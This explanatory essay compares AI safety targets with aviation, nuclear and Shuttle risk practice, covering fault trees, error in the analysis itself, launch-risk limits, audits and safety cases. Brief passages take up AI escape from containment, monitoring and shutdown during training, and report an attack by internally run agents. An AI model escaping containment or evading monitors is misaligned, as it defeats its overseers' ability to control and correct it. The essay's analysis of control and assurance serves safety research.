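| Route | Calculation | Chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Supply fails, valve stuck | 1/100,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Both computers fail | 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Either route | Sum of the two | 1.1 in 1 billion |

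The total is slightly over the limit, but the FAA accepts results up to about three times as high, since such calculations are never exact.

The stuck valve is dangerous because it is hidden. If mechanics tested it every 1,000 hours instead of every 100, the first route would become ten times as likely. Until 2024, American rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure left it one further failure away from disaster. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) restricts such designs by limiting the chance that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000 and the rate of the second failure to about once in 100,000 hours. The FAA's worked example includes a pair of failures with a combined probability of exactly one in a billion. The pair still breaks the new rule because the hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present.

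The calculation for the computers depends on their failing independently. Suppose that 1 in 100 computer failures has a cause that disables both, such as overheating in the bay that holds them. Both now fail together about once in

100,000 × 100 = 10 million hours

That is 1,000 times the rate in the table and 100 times the limit, although neither computer has become less reliable. To bring shared failures back down to 1 in 10 billion, engineers would have to ensure that no more than 1 in 100,000 computer failures affected both computers.

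Engineers therefore do a separate search for shared causes of failure. According to the FAA, they check which equipment sits close together, what an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could damage at once, and whether the same mistake in design, manufacture or maintenance could affect every backup.

Software failures are even harder to quantify, because two computers running the same program have the same bugs. The JAA guidance says its methods do not directly apply to software, since nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing. Regulators instead require more rigorous development and checking where a failure would do more harm. Holding an AI model to aviation's one-in-a-billion target would therefore require a failure probability that aviation regulators do not calculate even for ordinary software.

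### Two predictions and what happened

In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* reports that the estimate was about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which was higher than the industry had implicitly assumed. At that rate, some 500 reactors would have one core melt every 40 years.

Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about one. Cores have melted in three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. (Smaller partial melts, such as the one at the Fermi reactor in 1966, would raise the count.) If the study's rate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The 95% confidence interval from three accidents runs from about one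 per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300. This includes the study's rate, so the study may have been right.

The comparison looks worse if we count reactors instead of accidents, because three melted down at Fukushima, bringing the total to five. At the study's rate, the chance of five or more independent meltdowns would be only about 0.4%. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami knocked out power to all of them. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design quite unlike the American reactors in the study. American reactors alone have had one such accident in between 4,000 and 5,000 reactor-years, and at the study's rate the chance of at least one was about one in five.

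The study's estimate was therefore reasonable, and perhaps a few times too low. But in 1978 a review panel appointed by the NRC concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC nevertheless used the method more widely after Three Mile Island. A fault tree can show which failures matter most even when its estimate of the overall probability is unreliable.

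Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk within NASA were much further apart. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

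Two of the Space Shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the vehicle. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The first loss, *Challenger*, came on the 25th flight, and on the managers' estimate the chance of a loss by then was only 1 in 4,000.

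The managers had not calculated their number from the failure rates of parts. Feynman quoted a NASA document stating that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success must be very close to 1. Managers then took the level of safety NASA needed as an estimate of how safe the Shuttle was. The same could easily happen with a target for AI if the company that has to meet it also estimates how safe its system is.

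### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A risk calculation can rest on a false theory, leave something out or contain a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out what this does to very small probabilities in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster, and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

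A report normally gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in ten million, which makes the real risk about 100 times the reported one. Because almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, having another team check the argument by a different method could change the estimate far more than refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion.

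The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. More precise calculations based on the same assumption would not have revealed the error.

Nobody knows P(X | not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most things that engineers misjudge do not end in disaster. In the example, though, the risk from a possible flaw in the argument exceeds the calculated risk as soon as P(X | not A) is above one in a million, which is a low threshold for a new technology. The formula is a reason to treat any claim of one in a billion as mostly a claim about how reliable the analysts are, though not a reason to assume the worst.

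A numerical limit does not prevent mistaken assumptions, such as Boeing's about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would react. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document what they assume about pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

### As good as people, or below a fixed limit

A safety target for AI that takes over dangerous work can either require the AI to do no worse than the experts it replaces or set a fixed limit on the worst outcomes, regardless of how well the experts do.

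The comparison is natural because the alternative to the AI is usually a person. Turning down a system that is safer than people, on the grounds that it misses some ideal, would leave everyone with the more dangerous option. But someone has to measure the human rate first, and how much evidence that takes varies enormously:

- For the whole of commercial aviation, the rate is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. To show by trial alone that an AI crew did no worse, with 95% confidence, it would have to make about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. That is more than five months of the world's air traffic.
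- Canadian laboratories have about 60 confirmed exposures a year per 1,000 licences. Fifty laboratories could match that in one year by having no exposures. The trial would reveal almost nothing about the risk of a pathogen escape that starts an epidemic.
- For accidental nuclear war, the human record is compatible with any yearly risk up to 3.9%, so "no worse than people" would set no useful limit at all.

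Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the comparison with people. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that regulators should treat AI like any other safety-critical machine because it fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. This premise is a strong argument against relying on average error rates, as the earlier example of the thousand sites illustrates, but a weaker one for ignoring human performance. If people already had only one accident in ten million tasks, a fixed limit of one in a million would allow AI ten times as many.

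Anyone setting a fixed limit must also specify which kind of risk it covers. *Individual risk* is one person's yearly chance of dying from the hazard. *Societal risk* is the chance of an event that kills many people. In a city of a million, one hazard might kill ten residents every year and another might kill 10,000 once in a thousand years. The individual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year in both cases, so only a limit on societal risk can distinguish between them.

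Khlaaf and Myers West trace this distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that autocratic governments cared too much about societal risk, because they were protecting the regime, and that democracies considered a mixture of both kinds of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West use this to criticise AI policy that gives most weight to national survival or speculative extinction risks. But there are ordinary reasons to limit societal risk separately, for example because hospitals that can treat ten casualties a year cannot treat 10,000 in a week.

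Using both kinds of target would avoid the worst faults of each. An AI system would have to do no worse than people on average, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would have to stay below a fixed limit. The second condition is much harder to check, because testing cannot confirm very small probabilities.

### A maximum chance of accidental launch

In the War on the Rocks article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that the nuclear states agree on the highest acceptable probability of an accidental launch, for example one in ten million a year, and that each state choose how to meet it. They recommend this instead of promising to keep a person in control, which they think creates a false sense of security because a person can act on bad information from a machine.

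*Performance-based* regulation sets a required result and leaves open how to achieve it. The NRC gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. One advantage is that the rule need not change whenever the technology does.

To check a command system, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which starts from one fault and follows what each safeguard does next. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack once a year. Automatic checks miss the error one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning launches one time in ten. The chance of an accidental launch is then

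1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 a year

That risk is 100 times the proposed limit. It would meet the limit only if the AI made such a report once a century. If the officers' screens also drew on the AI's analysis, and the officers therefore always missed what the automatic checks missed, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000 a year.

Realistic simulations could help estimate how often the AI reports a false attack. Exercises could show how often officers catch the error, if they do not know they are in an exercise. The chance that a leader launches is the least well-supported estimate, as it was in Barrett and colleagues' model.

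Their estimates also suggest that the proposed limit is demanding. Even the bottom of their main range, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the limit. An AI system that halved their median risk of 0.9% would still leave the risk at 45,000 times the limit. Such a system would meet Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, but not the limit they give as an example, so they would have to decide which takes priority.

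They also overstate the precedent when they write that by 1986 the NRC had set a benchmark of at most one large radioactive release per million reactor-years. According to NRC (1998), the commission had only proposed the figure for further study, and its staff later found they could not make it work as a guideline. An older NRC policy also reserved the safety goals for general use, not for decisions about particular plants. If regulators with access to every American reactor found this difficult, rival governments that hide their command systems from one another will find it much harder.

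Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still consider the attempt worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. This is a fair reason to do the analysis, but one state still could not verify another's figure.

### Who sets the limit

AI developers have written their own safety frameworks, which set the capability levels at which the company adds safeguards to a model or holds it back. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object that companies with a financial interest in releasing a model are deciding how much danger the public should accept. Starr thought that in a democracy the engineer's job ends with estimating the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide whether to accept it.

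They also find the frameworks too vague to test. A company may promise that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but not define such a catastrophe or say how small its probability must be. Established industrial standards are more specific, and grade a protective device by how often it fails when needed. A device in the lowest of the four grades may fail up to one time in ten, and a device in the highest no more than one time in 10,000. A filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests to a chatbot would be on the border between the two lowest grades.

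The criticism of vagueness is sound, but safety targets have been set less democratically than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Officials derived aviation's one-in-a-billion target from two rough estimates and an arbitrary 100, without a public vote. But those officials worked for a public authority, not the manufacturer, and decades of flights have since tested the result. AI companies set their own thresholds, which have no comparable record to test them against.

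Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing what it is for. Regulators certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. On this view, a developer's general tests of a model provide little evidence that it is safe in a missile warning centre. The argument is right about accidents, but it sets deliberate misuse aside as a different problem from safety. The main worry about AI in pathogen research is deliberate misuse of a general model, which a limit for each approved use would not cover.

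### Incident reports and audits

Setting a limit requires data on failures, and AI still has no routine for collecting them like aviation's. Ortega proposes one for the United States. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a *national security case*, a document arguing that the model does not pose certain extreme threats. The company might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit a weakness in a computer network.

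An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that document, including near misses in which no one was harmed. If an amateur broke into a test network with the model's help, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and order every relevant company to improve its safeguards, not just the one that had the incident.

The proposal works only if the claims are specific, because no event can weaken a claim that a model is "reasonably safe". The agency would also need to know how much people use each model, since 50 incidents in a million tasks and 50 in a billion are very different rates. And the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which came from agents that OpenAI was running internally.

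Audits would test whether a company's safety claims are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the second level soon for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

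The auditors would need access to the inner workings of models, training records and staff. They would also need financial independence, supported by measures such as waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. Because developers change their systems constantly, each finding would expire once the conditions it relied on changed. Such an audit could catch a company that exaggerated its test results or ignored its own rules, but it could not establish that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, because the company itself lacks the evidence.

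### Safety cases and the hazards nobody has listed

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Ortega's national security case adapts this idea. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, which would require making the argument before there is a finished model to test.

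For a training run, the company would have to show that the computers running the model would contain it even if it tried to escape, that someone would notice an escape in time, and that people could then shut the model down. Attempts by outside experts to break the containment would be useful evidence. Tests of an earlier version would be weaker evidence, because training is meant to make the model more capable. Engineers would also have to check that no single fault could disable both the containment and the monitoring.

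Khlaaf and Myers West insist that the limit on acceptable risk be set before the safety case and separately from it. The safety case then has to show that the system stays below that limit. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for letting the safety case produce the target. A known weakness of safety cases is that the people writing them look for favourable evidence. Engineers counter this by writing possible objections into the case and answering each one.

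A safety case can address only objections that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem for AI. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to count it. For advanced AI, analysts cannot even list the catastrophes whose probabilities they want to estimate.

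Carpenter and colleagues propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, and asks what each would cost them. For AI, one group would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent and to repeat the exercise regularly, so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined.

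Writing out the details can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, because a vaguely feared outcome may turn out to require several unlikely steps. But the insurers would have no past losses to check their figures against, and however many scenarios they listed, they couldn't tell how many they had missed. They would still need Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category for the missing scenarios, and for a new technology it could be the largest entry in the calculation.
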